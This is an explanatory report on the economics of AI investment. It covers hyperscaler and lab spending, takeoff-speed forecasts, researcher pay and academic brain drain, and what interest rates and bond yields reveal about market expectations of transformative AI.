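Demand explains Meta's spending least well. Meta has had no large cloud business to pay for its data centres, yet it raised capital spending by 84 percent in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg said that September that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. Sundar Pichai of Google had similarly told investors in July 2024 that under-investing was a far greater danger than over-investing. By 2026 this view was common among the technology giants, according to 劉's *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*. Zuckerberg's argument combines rivalry with belief, because the risk he described was being late to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which assumes that superintelligence is coming.

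Belief in transformative AI is easiest to find at the labs. In its prospectus, Anthropic bets that AI will change the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. OpenAI had costs of 34 billion dollars in 2025 against revenue of 13 billion, and it lost nearly 7 billion more in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook (2026). Investors nevertheless gave it 122 billion that year at a valuation of 852 billion. But they didn't have to believe in transformative AI to invest. If OpenAI's revenue triples twice more from its 2025 level, it will reach about 118 billion a year. The valuation is about seven times that, and investors value many mature technology companies at seven times their revenue or more.

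Strong belief that transformative AI is near also doesn't reliably lead to the most spending. Dario Amodei of Anthropic criticised rivals in December 2025 for taking too much risk, and later said his company was spending somewhat less than some of them, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Anthropic had planned for slower growth than it got. In October 2025, its base case for 2026 was a revenue run rate of 20 billion dollars and its target was 26 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion*. By the end of July 2026, the run rate had reportedly reached 65 billion. Fitzgerald, who counts how often executives mention superintelligence on earnings calls, found no mentions from Amazon or Google in October 2026. The count is a crude test, because executives choose their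 words carefully in front of shareholders, but it shows that the companies with the biggest budgets don't need to cite that belief publicly to justify them.

Microsoft's behaviour in late 2024 is also hard to explain by belief alone. It knew OpenAI's needs better than any other company, yet it slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of data-centre capacity and told investors that capex growth would slow. Platformonomics has no firm explanation for the pause but notes that the two companies were renegotiating their partnership at the time. In January 2025 OpenAI announced the Stargate project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX instead. Microsoft reversed its guidance a quarter later. When one backer hesitates, a lab needs only one other that is more optimistic and has the money, so total spending can depend more on what the most optimistic funders believe than on what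 the average funder believes.

AI labs that believe transformative AI is near can also create demand for cloud companies. In September 2025, OpenAI signed a five-year cloud contract with Oracle worth $300 billion, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Oracle can present the contract to its shareholders as a customer order, but OpenAI can pay only if its sales grow enormously or investors keep funding it.

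This channel could explain only a modest part of the spending up to 2025. OpenAI's total costs that year plus Anthropic's 7.3 billion dollars for compute and infrastructure came to about 41 billion dollars, or a tenth of hyperscaler capex. A year's rent can support construction worth more than that rent, because data centre owners expect to collect rent for several years. Still, Epoch AI estimates in its study of who uses AI compute that most of it probably doesn't go to frontier labs.

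Shareholders have increasingly backed the demand explanation. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that in July 2026 Microsoft announced its fastest cloud growth in four years and gained $450 billion in market value in a day, the largest one-day gain of any company in history. Meta's shares fell nearly 8 percent after it paired large spending commitments with a weak sales forecast, and Alphabet's fell 7 percent after it raised its capital spending plans. The analyst Ken Gawrelski said that investors had cared a year or so earlier about how much a company could spend, but now wanted to see a return.

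Alphabet kept its spending guidance in October and Meta raised the bottom of its range, even though both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. Present demand, then, best explains the spending at Amazon and Microsoft, while rivalry explains more of it at Meta and Alphabet. Belief in transformative AI matters most for the labs' funding, but it may become more important to the hyperscalers as contracts like Oracle's come due.

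### Does money arrive gradually or in a rush?

Researchers had argued about the timing of investment years before ChatGPT. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, predicted a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would still be much faster than it is now, when output takes more than twenty years to double. The takeoff is slow only in the sense that AI visibly transforms the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

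Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will have built a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He expects investors to anticipate large returns and increase funding early. By the time transformative AI is close, he argues, well-funded competitors will have found the easy improvements, so no small group will be able to leap ahead through an idea or a level of spending that others overlooked.

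Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed, most fully in a written debate with Christiano in 2021. He thinks markets can miss such returns until late. An invention often looks like a good investment only after someone has made it work, and the few people who understand it earlier may not control much money. Regulation could also keep capable AI out of sectors such as housing and medicine, so output might barely rise until very powerful systems exist. In that case, investors who wait for evidence in economic statistics would act too late.

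How fast money comes into AI depends heavily on whether an AI that can do only part of a job is worth paying for. Suppose a company spends 100,000 dollars a year on a job. If an AI that does half of it saves 50,000 dollars, revenue will grow as the technology improves, and investors can follow that growth. But if a person must check everything until the AI is 95 percent reliable, an AI that is 94 percent reliable may save almost nothing. A small improvement would then produce most of the savings at once, and money would come in suddenly.

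The years up to 2023 fit Yudkowsky's description rather well. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a niche product. OpenAI's 2022 revenue was reportedly $28 million, including the first month of ChatGPT. A better model in a more convenient form then raised the company's annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023. You and Bye suspect that coding agents crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Most investors did not anticipate either jump, and even Anthropic underestimated the second.

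The years since 2023 look more like Christiano's account. Companies have increased their spending every year, often building ahead of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue is about one thousandth of the world economy, according to You and Bye. That is far too little to have changed the world economy's growth much, so large sums have arrived before the transformation they are meant to pay for. But spending has risen steeply. Slok expects hyperscaler capex to rise from 0.6 percent of US GDP in 2023 to 3.1 percent in 2027. That pace is about 0.85 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.5 for housing investment at the height of the boom before the 2008 financial crisis.

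Nobody can yet say who was right, because whether investors came early or late depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, they will have rushed in about five years beforehand, after ignoring it for most of the preceding decade. If it arrives in 2045, they will have come more than twenty years early. The strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, in which serious money appears only at the very end, can be true only if transformative AI arrives soon.

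### How forecasters put spending into timelines

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, treats spending as one of three things that determine how much effective compute a developer can put into a single training run. In simplified form,

$$E_t = M_t \times h_t \times a_t$$

where $M_t$ is the money spent on the largest run in year $t$, $h_t$ the amount of computation that a dollar buys, and $a_t$ the gain from better algorithms since 2020. Transformative AI becomes affordable when $E_t$ exceeds the amount needed to train it. Cotra estimated that requirement by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs during childhood or the computation that evolution performed to produce brains. These comparisons differ by many orders of magnitude, so her result was a probability for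 each year, with a median of about 2050.

Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost about 1 billion dollars in 2025 and roughly 100 billion by about 2040, after which its cost could not exceed 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Extra spending can speed up progress only until a developer reaches that ceiling. If hardware and algorithms each become twice as good every two and a half years, together they multiply effective compute by ten about every four years. Spending ten times as much would then bring transformative AI forward by about four years. Going from 1 billion to 300 billion, about 1 percent of US GDP today, would bring it forward by about ten years, but a developer could do that only once.

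Cotra's spending path rises smoothly regardless of what AI can do. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, made investment depend on AI's capabilities. In his model, increases in effective compute let AI do a larger share of cognitive tasks. Once that share passes a "wake-up" threshold, investors recognise what AI is worth and raise spending on chips and research much faster, until they hit limits on how much of the economy can go to AI. AI also begins to do part of the research. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from readily automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them.

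A made-up example shows the threshold's effect. Suppose spending must grow a hundredfold, and that it grows by 20 percent a year before investors wake up and 70 percent a year afterwards. If they never wake up, reaching that level takes 25 years. If they wake up after five years it takes 12 years in total, and if they wake up after ten it takes 15. Waking up five years later therefore delays the result by only about three years, and shortens the fast-growth stage from seven years to five. GATE has no such threshold, because its planner foresees the value of automation from the start.

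In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended recent trends to project worldwide AI investment of about 150 billion dollars in 2024, 500 billion in 2026, 2 trillion in 2028 and 8 trillion in 2030. As part of his case, he argued that if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paid 100 dollars a month for an AI assistant, that product alone would bring in well over 100 billion dollars a year in revenue. He also expected governments to become involved once they saw AI as decisive for national security.

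### The forecasts against the record

Cotra's spending forecast for 2025 was close. She expected the largest training run to cost about 1 billion dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at about 500 million. Hyperscaler capex that year was more than 400 times her figure, but her forecast didn't cover that spending, which buys equipment that lasts for years and is used for serving customers, running experiments and ordinary cloud computing.

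Cotra's forecast for the following years looks too slow. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, with Anthropic's reaching nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. If the cost of the largest training run tripled every year from 500 million dollars in 2025, it would reach 100 billion around 2030, a decade earlier than Cotra forecast. Labs may not sustain that growth, and they may use a growing share of their compute to serve customers instead of training models.

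Hyperscalers' capital spending began growing faster in 2023, much as investment does in Davidson's model once AI reaches a certain level of capability. It grew by about 17 percent a year from 2020 to 2023. From the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025 it grew by 72 percent a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, which adds Oracle to the usual four companies. But the acceleration alone isn't enough to tell whether AI's capabilities changed investors' minds. Fear of a rival could also have caused it. Some of it was a rebound, since Amazon had cut its spending for two years after overbuilding during the pandemic.

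Aschenbrenner's forecast is the easiest to check, and it has been fairly accurate so far. The table compares it with the four companies' capex in billions of dollars, using Vanguard's figures for analysts' consensus in later years.

| Year | Aschenbrenner: AI investment worldwide | Hyperscaler capex |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 150 | 251 |
| 2026 | 500 | 720–740 (planned) |
| 2028 | 2,000 | 1,200 (consensus) |
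| 2030 | 8,000 | 1,200 (consensus) |

The columns measure different things, because hyperscaler capex includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out spending by all other investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, counts up to $88 billion more in 2026 from SpaceX, which now includes the AI lab xAI. Even if nobody else invested anything, Aschenbrenner's 2026 figure would be too high only if less than about two thirds of the four companies' capex were for AI.

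The companies' own guidance was less accurate, although it looked only a year ahead. In early 2025 it totaled roughly 320 billion dollars, using Microsoft's fiscal year, but they spent 416 billion. In January 2026 Fitzgerald put the total for the year at a little over 640 billion, and by October the companies had raised their plans by at least 80 billion. These underestimates are a reason to doubt the consensus that capex will level off after 2027, but they don't make it likely that capex will reach 8 trillion in 2030, which would be about a quarter of today's US GDP.

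An accurate spending forecast is also weak evidence for the timeline that comes with it. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was strikingly plausible by 2027, but investors would have spent the same money in 2026 whether or not he turns out to be right. A good forecast of total spending didn't protect him as an investor either. His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, held shares in several chip and data-centre companies and sold some of its positions after losses in July 2026, according to people familiar with the matter cited by NDTV Profit.

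## How does the prospect of returns move researchers?

AI companies can buy chips faster than they can find researchers. A chip factory takes about two years to build, but a student starting university now needs about four years for a first degree, several more for a doctorate, and years of practice before leading a large project. In the meantime, AI companies can grow only by hiring from rivals, universities and neighbouring fields, and much of the extra funding therefore goes to higher pay.

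### Why extra money raises pay

Using survey data on wages, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, above all in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the supply of scientists barely responds to pay in the short run. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary on the paper, mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rises. This makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation.

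A simple model shows how a budget splits between people and pay. Suppose the whole budget $E$ goes on salaries, and a 1 percent rise in pay attracts $\varepsilon$ percent more researchers. The number of researchers $L$ then follows

$$L \propto E^{\,\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is, for illustration, 0.5, doubling the budget adds 26 percent more researchers and raises pay by 59 percent. Judging the extra research by the extra spending would therefore greatly overestimate it. Goolsbee concluded that, for this reason, conventional estimates of how well government research spending works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. He also found that the higher wages crowd out private research, because companies without government money have to match them.

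AI labs spend much of their money on compute, so higher pay absorbs a smaller part of their budgets than it did in Goolsbee's setting. Crowding out still applies, though, because a university or small company competes for the same people as OpenAI, whether or not it benefits from the boom.

### Students respond late

Higher pay does attract students eventually, but they tend to arrive at the wrong time. Freeman (1976), in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers*, analysed why, using the US engineering market from 1948 to 1972. In his model, students choose a degree based on what engineers currently earn, but graduate about four years later, along with many others who made the same choice. Pay then falls, fewer students enrol, and a few years later engineers are scarce again.

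The size of these swings depends on how strongly enrolment responds to pay and how strongly pay responds to the number of graduates. Suppose 1 percent higher pay attracts 1.5 percent more students, and 1 percent more graduates lower pay by 0.5 percent. If pay is 20 percent above its normal level, 30 percent more students enrol, and when they graduate, pay falls to 15 percent below normal. Fewer students then enrol, and pay later rises to about 11 percent above normal. Each swing is 0.75 times the size of the one before (1.5 times 0.5), so pay gradually settles at its normal level. If the product were above 1, the swings would grow.

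Peter Syverson repeated Freeman's analysis in a 1988 thesis and extended it to 1986. The model still tracked enrolment closely, and research spending and starting pay were among the main influences. But students who look ahead can dampen the cycle, and so can immigration. The National Academies point out that the number of engineers has been able to change within about a year since the US expanded visas in 1990. The National Academies' *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) says shortages are likely to be short if doctoral students can move easily into new areas, and long if they need extensive retraining.

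Stanford HAI reports that the number of master's graduates in AI software fields in the US rose by 17 percent from 2023 to 2024, but that enrolment in computer science at four-year universities fell by 11 percent between 2024 and 2025, as automated coding appeared to reduce entry-level jobs. The fall in enrolment fits Freeman's account, because students respond to the jobs open to beginners rather than to what a lab pays a famous scientist. It could leave AI labs short of junior staff around the end of the decade. Immigration may help less than it used to. Two thirds of the 2024 master's graduates in AI software fields were not US residents, and Stanford HAI expects fewer foreign students because the federal government has revoked visas and discouraged enrolment.

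### What happens when a surge stops

Between 1998 and 2003 the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research. Universities expanded and hired many young researchers on salaries that depended on grants. When the growth stopped, more applicants had to compete for a limited number of grants. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the rapid rise and later slowdown caused "substantial adjustment problems" and left old problems with scientific careers unsolved. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the doubling did not appear to produce a dramatic increase in high-quality research and made some problems worse, especially for younger researchers.

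A budget can cause this damage just by ceasing to grow. Suppose every grant pays equal sums for four years, and the budget grows by 15 percent a year, which doubles it in about five years. If the budget then stays level, the only money for new grants comes from old ones that expire, which the agency awarded when its budget was much smaller. Money for new grants drops by 34 percent in a single year. Newly trained researchers looking for a first grant will notice the drop right away, though senior scientists with running grants may not.

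If the same budget had doubled over ten years, the drop would have been 19 percent. This supports Freeman and Van Reenen's argument, as summarised by the US non-profit SSTI, that rapid increases in research funding are much less effective than steady ones. They also argue that research funding trains people as well as producing knowledge, so they would favour younger researchers, who have more years left to use their training, over equally competent older ones.

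Many AI labs also pay for growth with money that funders must keep renewing, though not through four-year grants. If a lab hires expecting its next funding round to be a larger one, it could face the same problem when that round is only as big as the last.

### What AI companies pay

The supply of newly trained AI researchers has grown far more slowly than AI budgets. In the United States and Canada, 280 new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, a rise of 3 percent, according to the survey that Stanford HAI uses. Hyperscalers' capital spending rose by 58 percent over the same period. Industry's share of new PhDs fell from 77 to 65 percent because the number who stayed in academia almost doubled, from 79 to 145. (The 2024 share is 63 percent counting graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations.) These figures predate the pay offers of 2025 and 2026.

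In July 2025, Meta was recruiting for a new superintelligence lab, and reports put its largest signing payments at $100 million. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) recounts in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Ben Mann of Anthropic both said Meta was making such offers, but that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received $100 million for signing and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. *Why sky high pay for AI researchers is bad for the future* (2026) cites a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

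Pay has also risen for people who are not famous. Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received shares worth an average of 1.5 million dollars each in 2025. The total was about 6 billion dollars, almost half of the company's revenue that year. Pave (2026), which sells pay data, puts the median share grant for a newly hired senior AI research scientist at more than 4 million dollars. In China, Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that doctoral interns in core AI teams can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, compared with an average of 10,000 yuan a month two years earlier.

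Few people have the most valuable experience, because few companies own enough chips to provide it. A recruiter quoted in the same article estimated that only about 200 people in China could lead the large-scale training of a new model. A single failed experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, so someone who prevents one can be worth a very high salary. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies also pay to avoid the loss they would suffer if a rival hired the same person.

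Bidding for researchers moves them between companies without creating more of them. 宁明亮Seerning cites one count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they move. Wallstreetcn credits Zhou Chang, who left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, with helping ByteDance make a quick breakthrough in models that handle images and video. Poaching can therefore speed up progress across the industry while weakening the lead each company hoped to gain.

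### Companies funded on their founders' names

Researchers can also leave to start companies, and investors have valued some of these very highly before they had anything to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Investors valued it at about 32 billion dollars in 2025, although it had no commercial product, according to tportal's *Ova industrija stvorila je tržište rada kakvo Silicijska dolina nije vidjela*. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2024, was reportedly valued at more than 5 billion dollars before its first product.

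Investors can justify these valuations without much confidence in the company. The 10-trillion-dollar prize from the earlier example, five years away, would be worth about 6 trillion today if it were certain to arrive. Safe Superintelligence's valuation of 32 billion is about half a percent of that, so a 5 percent chance that the company would capture a tenth of the prize would roughly justify it.

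An investor in an AI start-up could also profit without believing in transformative AI, because a larger company may pay to get its team. Mediafax's *Salarii de un milion de dolari pe an și bonusuri uriașe* reports that Meta paid 14.3 billion dollars for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and recruited its founder, Alexandr Wang. According to tportal, Meta also explored buying Safe Superintelligence. High valuations for such start-ups therefore partly reflect what investors expect larger companies to pay for researchers, and they depend on those companies' budgets.

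### What universities lose

The move out of universities began long before ChatGPT. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census records for 42,000 AI researchers. Industry employed 48 percent of them in 2001 and 68 percent in 2019. Annual pay for the best-paid 1 percent in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. In academia, it rose from $301,000 to only $392,000. Researchers who moved to industry then published 65 percent fewer papers a year but obtained several times as many patents.

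Talented people might have moved anyway, so Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, approximated a random experiment. They compared researchers whose first submission to a leading AI conference was accepted with similar researchers whose equally well-rated papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. Companies evidently use publications to find recruits early. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses roughly 1,050 AI papers a year because researchers choose these firms over academic posts, though they caution that the calculation is rough because some researchers may publish unusually often just before they move. But the number of highly cited AI papers from those who moved rose.

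Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, examined what happens to students whose AI professors leave. They used LinkedIn profiles to identify 211 AI professors at North American universities who left fully or partly for industry between 2004 and 2018, including 62 who founded start-ups. For each university and year, they compared the share of AI professors who had left with the number of later graduates who founded AI companies. They controlled for lasting differences between universities, changes over time and each computer science department's ranking.

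Fewer graduates founded AI companies when more tenured professors had left their university four to six years before they graduated. When departures in that period were one standard deviation higher, the number of founders was nearly 5 percent lower, and those founders raised 20 percent less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, which Gofman and Jin think is because those students had already learned something from the professor. Other software start-ups from the same universities showed no decline, which suggests that a general problem at those universities was not the cause.

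The timing makes lost teaching a plausible cause, but the study's design can't rule out every other explanation, such as companies hiring a professor and later recruiting from the same department. The effect on founders is small in absolute terms. The average university in the sample produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5 percent decline means about one fewer founder per university every thirty years. The loss to research training could be larger, but founder counts don't measure it.

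Stanford HAI says the rising number of new PhDs in academia challenges the claim that universities face a brain drain. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in a report described by Inside Higher Ed, denies that a distorted job market explains the shortage of AI professors. But new PhDs can't quickly replace the senior professors whose departures mattered most in Gofman and Jin's data. Industry also hired about as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, so more of them may have stayed in academia partly because companies had not added entry-level openings.

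### If the money goes away

A fall in funding would probably reduce researchers' pay more than their number. In the simple model above, halving the budget lowers pay by 37 percent and headcount by 21 percent. The way AI companies pay makes this more likely. Base salaries differ little between AI research scientists and machine-learning engineers, according to Pave, and most of the researchers' premium comes in shares, which lose value when a company's valuation drops. A researcher could take a large pay cut and still have no better-paid job to go to.

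The model leaves out companies that close or abandon a project and lose whole teams at once. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026) reports that Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence group in July 2026, even during the boom, to concentrate on other priorities. Employees of failed start-ups may also find that their shares are worthless. 宁明亮Seerning warns that this can happen to ordinary staff even when a large company hires the founders.

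China offers some evidence on where such people go. Fewer companies there now train their own general-purpose models from scratch, and a recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) thinks only about a dozen can sustain the cost. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the big internet firms in a year. Some joined rivals, while others founded specialised start-ups or led AI projects in traditional industries. Much of what they know evidently carries over to applied work. But commercial uses of AI were booming at the time, and a general fall in funding could eliminate those jobs too.

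Experience with very large training runs is the hardest to use elsewhere, since only a company with tens of thousands of chips needs it. Universities could take back some researchers, but they can't offer that much compute. If funding recovered within a year or two, most of these people could return to their old work with their skills largely intact. A longer fall in funding would also discourage new students, and AI labs would be short of researchers only years later, perhaps just as they started hiring again.

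## Do financial markets expect transformative AI soon?

The investors who fund AI labs control only a small part of the world's capital. Pension funds, insurers, banks and ordinary savers hold most of the rest, and few of them have to take a view on AI. Their expectations still affect AI companies because they help set the interest rates at which everyone borrows. Government bonds may be a good place to look for those expectations, because transformative AI would change how much a safe payment in twenty years is worth to almost anyone, including people who own no technology shares.

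### The interest-rate test

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) to judge when investors expect transformative AI. People save partly to have more to spend later, so someone who expects to be either far richer or dead in ten years has less reason to save. If enough people held either belief, they would save less and borrow more, and real rates would rise. The test therefore doesn't require knowing whether investors expect AI to bring prosperity or extinction.

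The simplest version is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Impatience, $\rho$, is the return people would demand for waiting a year even if they weren't getting richer. $\theta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they grow richer (GATE uses the same letter for the discount rate instead). Someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much if $\theta$ is 1, and a quarter as much if $\theta$ is 2.

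With $\rho$ at 1 percent and $\theta$ at 1, growth of 2 percent a year implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent implies 11 percent. Economists disagree about $\theta$. Chow and colleagues cite a range of 0.5 to 5, so the same increase in growth could raise the real rate by 4 to 40 percentage points. Their benchmark for transformative AI is growth of 30 percent a year, which implies a real rate of 31 percent if $\theta$ is 1.

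A yearly chance $\delta$ that humanity goes extinct works like extra impatience, since nobody would be alive to spend the savings:

$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \theta g$$

A 2 percent yearly risk would raise the two rates in the example from 3 and 11 percent to 5 and 13 percent.

A long-term bond's yield reflects average expected growth over all the years until it pays out. If investors were certain that growth would stay at 2 percent for ten years and then run at 10 percent for twenty, the 30-year real rate would be about 8.3 percent, compared with 3 percent if they expected no acceleration. But if they gave the acceleration only a 10 percent chance, the rate would be just 3.3 percent, and even odds would raise it only to 4.7 percent. The bond pays the same amount in either case, and people value that payment much more in the future where they are poorer, so the price depends mostly on the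 slow-growth future. Low rates are therefore good evidence against a confident, widespread belief that transformative AI is near, but poor evidence against a belief that it has a one-in-ten chance.

### What interest rates have shown

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds to check that growth and real interest rates are connected in practice. Payments on these bonds rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. This evidence is suggestive at best because the periods overlap (ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years).

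They also collected professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries over about thirty years. To estimate real interest rates, they subtracted expected inflation from ordinary bond yields and, where they had the data, removed the part that compensates investors for default risk. Real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth, and rose when those expectations rose. In another test, they used news about patents to isolate changes in expected growth that were unrelated to other influences on interest rates. They concluded that expecting faster growth raises long-term real rates.

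Other economists have found a weaker link between growth and real interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi, whose study of bond yields is described below, list several papers that report a modest or even negative relationship. The studies disagree partly because they measure expected inflation differently, and many earlier ones inferred it from past inflation. None of these datasets includes a country where people expected growth of 30 percent a year, so applying the results to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

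In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Halperin still favoured the first explanation in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He added that real rates can be used to rule out only an extreme acceleration in growth in the near future, because even growth of 5 percent a year, which would be astounding, would be hard to detect in them.

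The rule can also fail if growth doesn't make an extra dollar less valuable. If people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, a boom that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. New goods could have the same effect. For example, people who expect to be able to buy a longer life in 2045 may save for it however rich they become. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth is not one thing. In these cases, expecting prosperity would leave rates unchanged, though expecting extinction would still raise them.

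### Bond yields around AI releases

Interest rates change for many reasons, so their level alone is weak evidence of what markets expect from AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, instead studied how bond yields moved around 15 major model releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. They compared yields 15 trading days before each release with yields up to 15 trading days after it. The window starts before the release because outsiders sometimes get to try a model early.

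Yields fell, whereas they should have risen if releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. The median decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for most US government bonds, and yields stayed lower for the rest of the window. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds declined similarly.

To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same two years. About 4 percent of the sets produced a median change in 30-year government bond yields as extreme as the one around the releases, compared with 23 percent for one-year bonds. News about transformative AI should show up in long-term yields, so this pattern fits an effect of AI. But the moves around releases, ignoring their direction, were no larger than those around random dates. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large moves in both directions, because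 some releases would excite investors and others would disappoint them.

The implied change in beliefs looks large. In the paper's model, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.208 percentage points a year if $\theta$ is 1, or by half that if $\theta$ is 2. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly probability of "doom" (extinction) or "bliss" (an end to scarcity) by 0.208 points. Both outcomes affect bond prices in the same way, because an extra dollar is worthless in either. Adding up the 15 releases gives a fall of 3.12 points in expected yearly growth if $\theta$ is 1, though this sum is unreliable because the event windows overlap. A fall that large is more than all the growth a rich country normally expects, so either investors had been very optimistic beforehand or something other than AI explains part of the decline.

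The new models might have disappointed investors, but they did not disappoint forecasters on Metaculus, who moved their forecasts for a weak form of AGI earlier around the releases and did not clearly change their forecasts for a more demanding form. Investors could also have been impressed by the models but doubted that they would raise economic growth much. Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower yields, since people save more when the future looks riskier. In the economic model, though, that would have lowered yields more at longer maturities, and Andrews and Farboodi found an almost uniform shift in the rates for years five to ten.

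The result held in several checks, including controlling for economic news and dropping any single date. Dropping single dates matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both released models four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors had other reasons to buy safe bonds. The result was weaker in 2024 alone, when the decline in yields was no longer statistically significant by the end of the window. Andrews and Farboodi accept that something else may have moved yields. The study is moderate evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but it does not support the idea that each new model convinced them that transformative AI was near.

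### Saving to own the machines

A belief in transformative AI might also make people save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI will one day take over all human work. The wages will then go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households will control more of it. If household $i$ owns capital $k_i$ and the average household owns $K$, its share of AI labour is proportional to

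$$\left(\frac{k_i}{K}\right)^{\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, every household gets an equal share of AI labour. If it is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more AI labour, and at higher values the share going to richer households is larger still.

Each household therefore saves to get ahead of the others. Since the households in the model are identical, they all save equally and give up consumption without getting ahead. Interest rates rise in this model, although more saving would normally lower them. A household with spare money can buy capital, which earns a return and a claim on future AI labour, or lend the money, which earns only interest. It will lend only if the interest rate makes up for the lost claim. The return on capital, however, falls as households accumulate more of it.

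Maresca calculated the effect for two sets of beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and the other on Metaculus. The table shows real interest rates in the first year after people adopt these beliefs.

| Beliefs about arrival | Competition for AI labour | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | None ($\lambda = 0$) | 3.05% | 7.21% |
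| Cotra | Proportional to wealth ($\lambda = 1$) | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | None ($\lambda = 0$) | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | Proportional to wealth ($\lambda = 1$) | 16.34% | 12.47% |

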